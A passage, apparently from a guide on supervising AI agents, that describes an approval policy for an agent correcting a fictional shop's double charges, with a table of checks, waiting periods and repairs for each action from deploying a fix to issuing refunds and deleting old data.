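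With this policy, the agent would still put 60 test charges on its list, but the comparison with the payment company's records would remove them within minutes. The manager would read and approve the remaining 140 names, perhaps an hour after the agent began. Those customers would have their refunds much earlier than the engineer originally found the mistake, and the notice the next morning would give the right number.

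The holds below are choices for this fictional shop. A business with slower checks or costlier delays would choose different holds, based on its own records of how soon it finds errors.

| Effect | What it must pass | Hold | Reason for the hold | Repair if it is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the order database | A read-only account with no route to outside addresses | None | The query changes nothing, and the agent needs the result | Draw up the list again |
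| Deploy the checkout fix | Automatic tests | None after the tests, then a tenth of customers for 15 minutes before everyone gets it | Every hour of delay charges more customers twice, but a short first stage exposes a badly broken checkout | Restore the old code or correct the new code, and contact customers whose orders it rejected |
| Email "We are checking your order" | The manager's approval of the wording and recipients | None after approval | The message is true whatever the check finds | Send one short follow-up |
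| Refund each customer, as a separate transaction | A match with the payment company's records, the manager's approval of the list, and a last check that nobody has refunded or disputed the charge | Until the manager has read the list, with a reminder after an hour | The reading may find errors that software missed, and waiting longer would only delay money that customers are owed | Cancel the refund if possible, otherwise ask for repayment |
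| Email "Your refund is on its way" | Stripe's confirmation of that customer's refund | Ten emails first, the rest an hour later | The message is untrue before the refund leaves, and the first replies may reveal a mistake | Send one correction |
| Post the public notice | The manager's approval, and a customer count taken from confirmed refunds | Until the next morning | Delay costs little, the count may change, and copies survive deletion | Publish a dated correction on the same page |
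| Delete data that only the old checkout needs | A successful test of restoring the backup | One week | The shop needs this data to put the old code back, and its weekly accounts may reveal a late error | Restore the backup |
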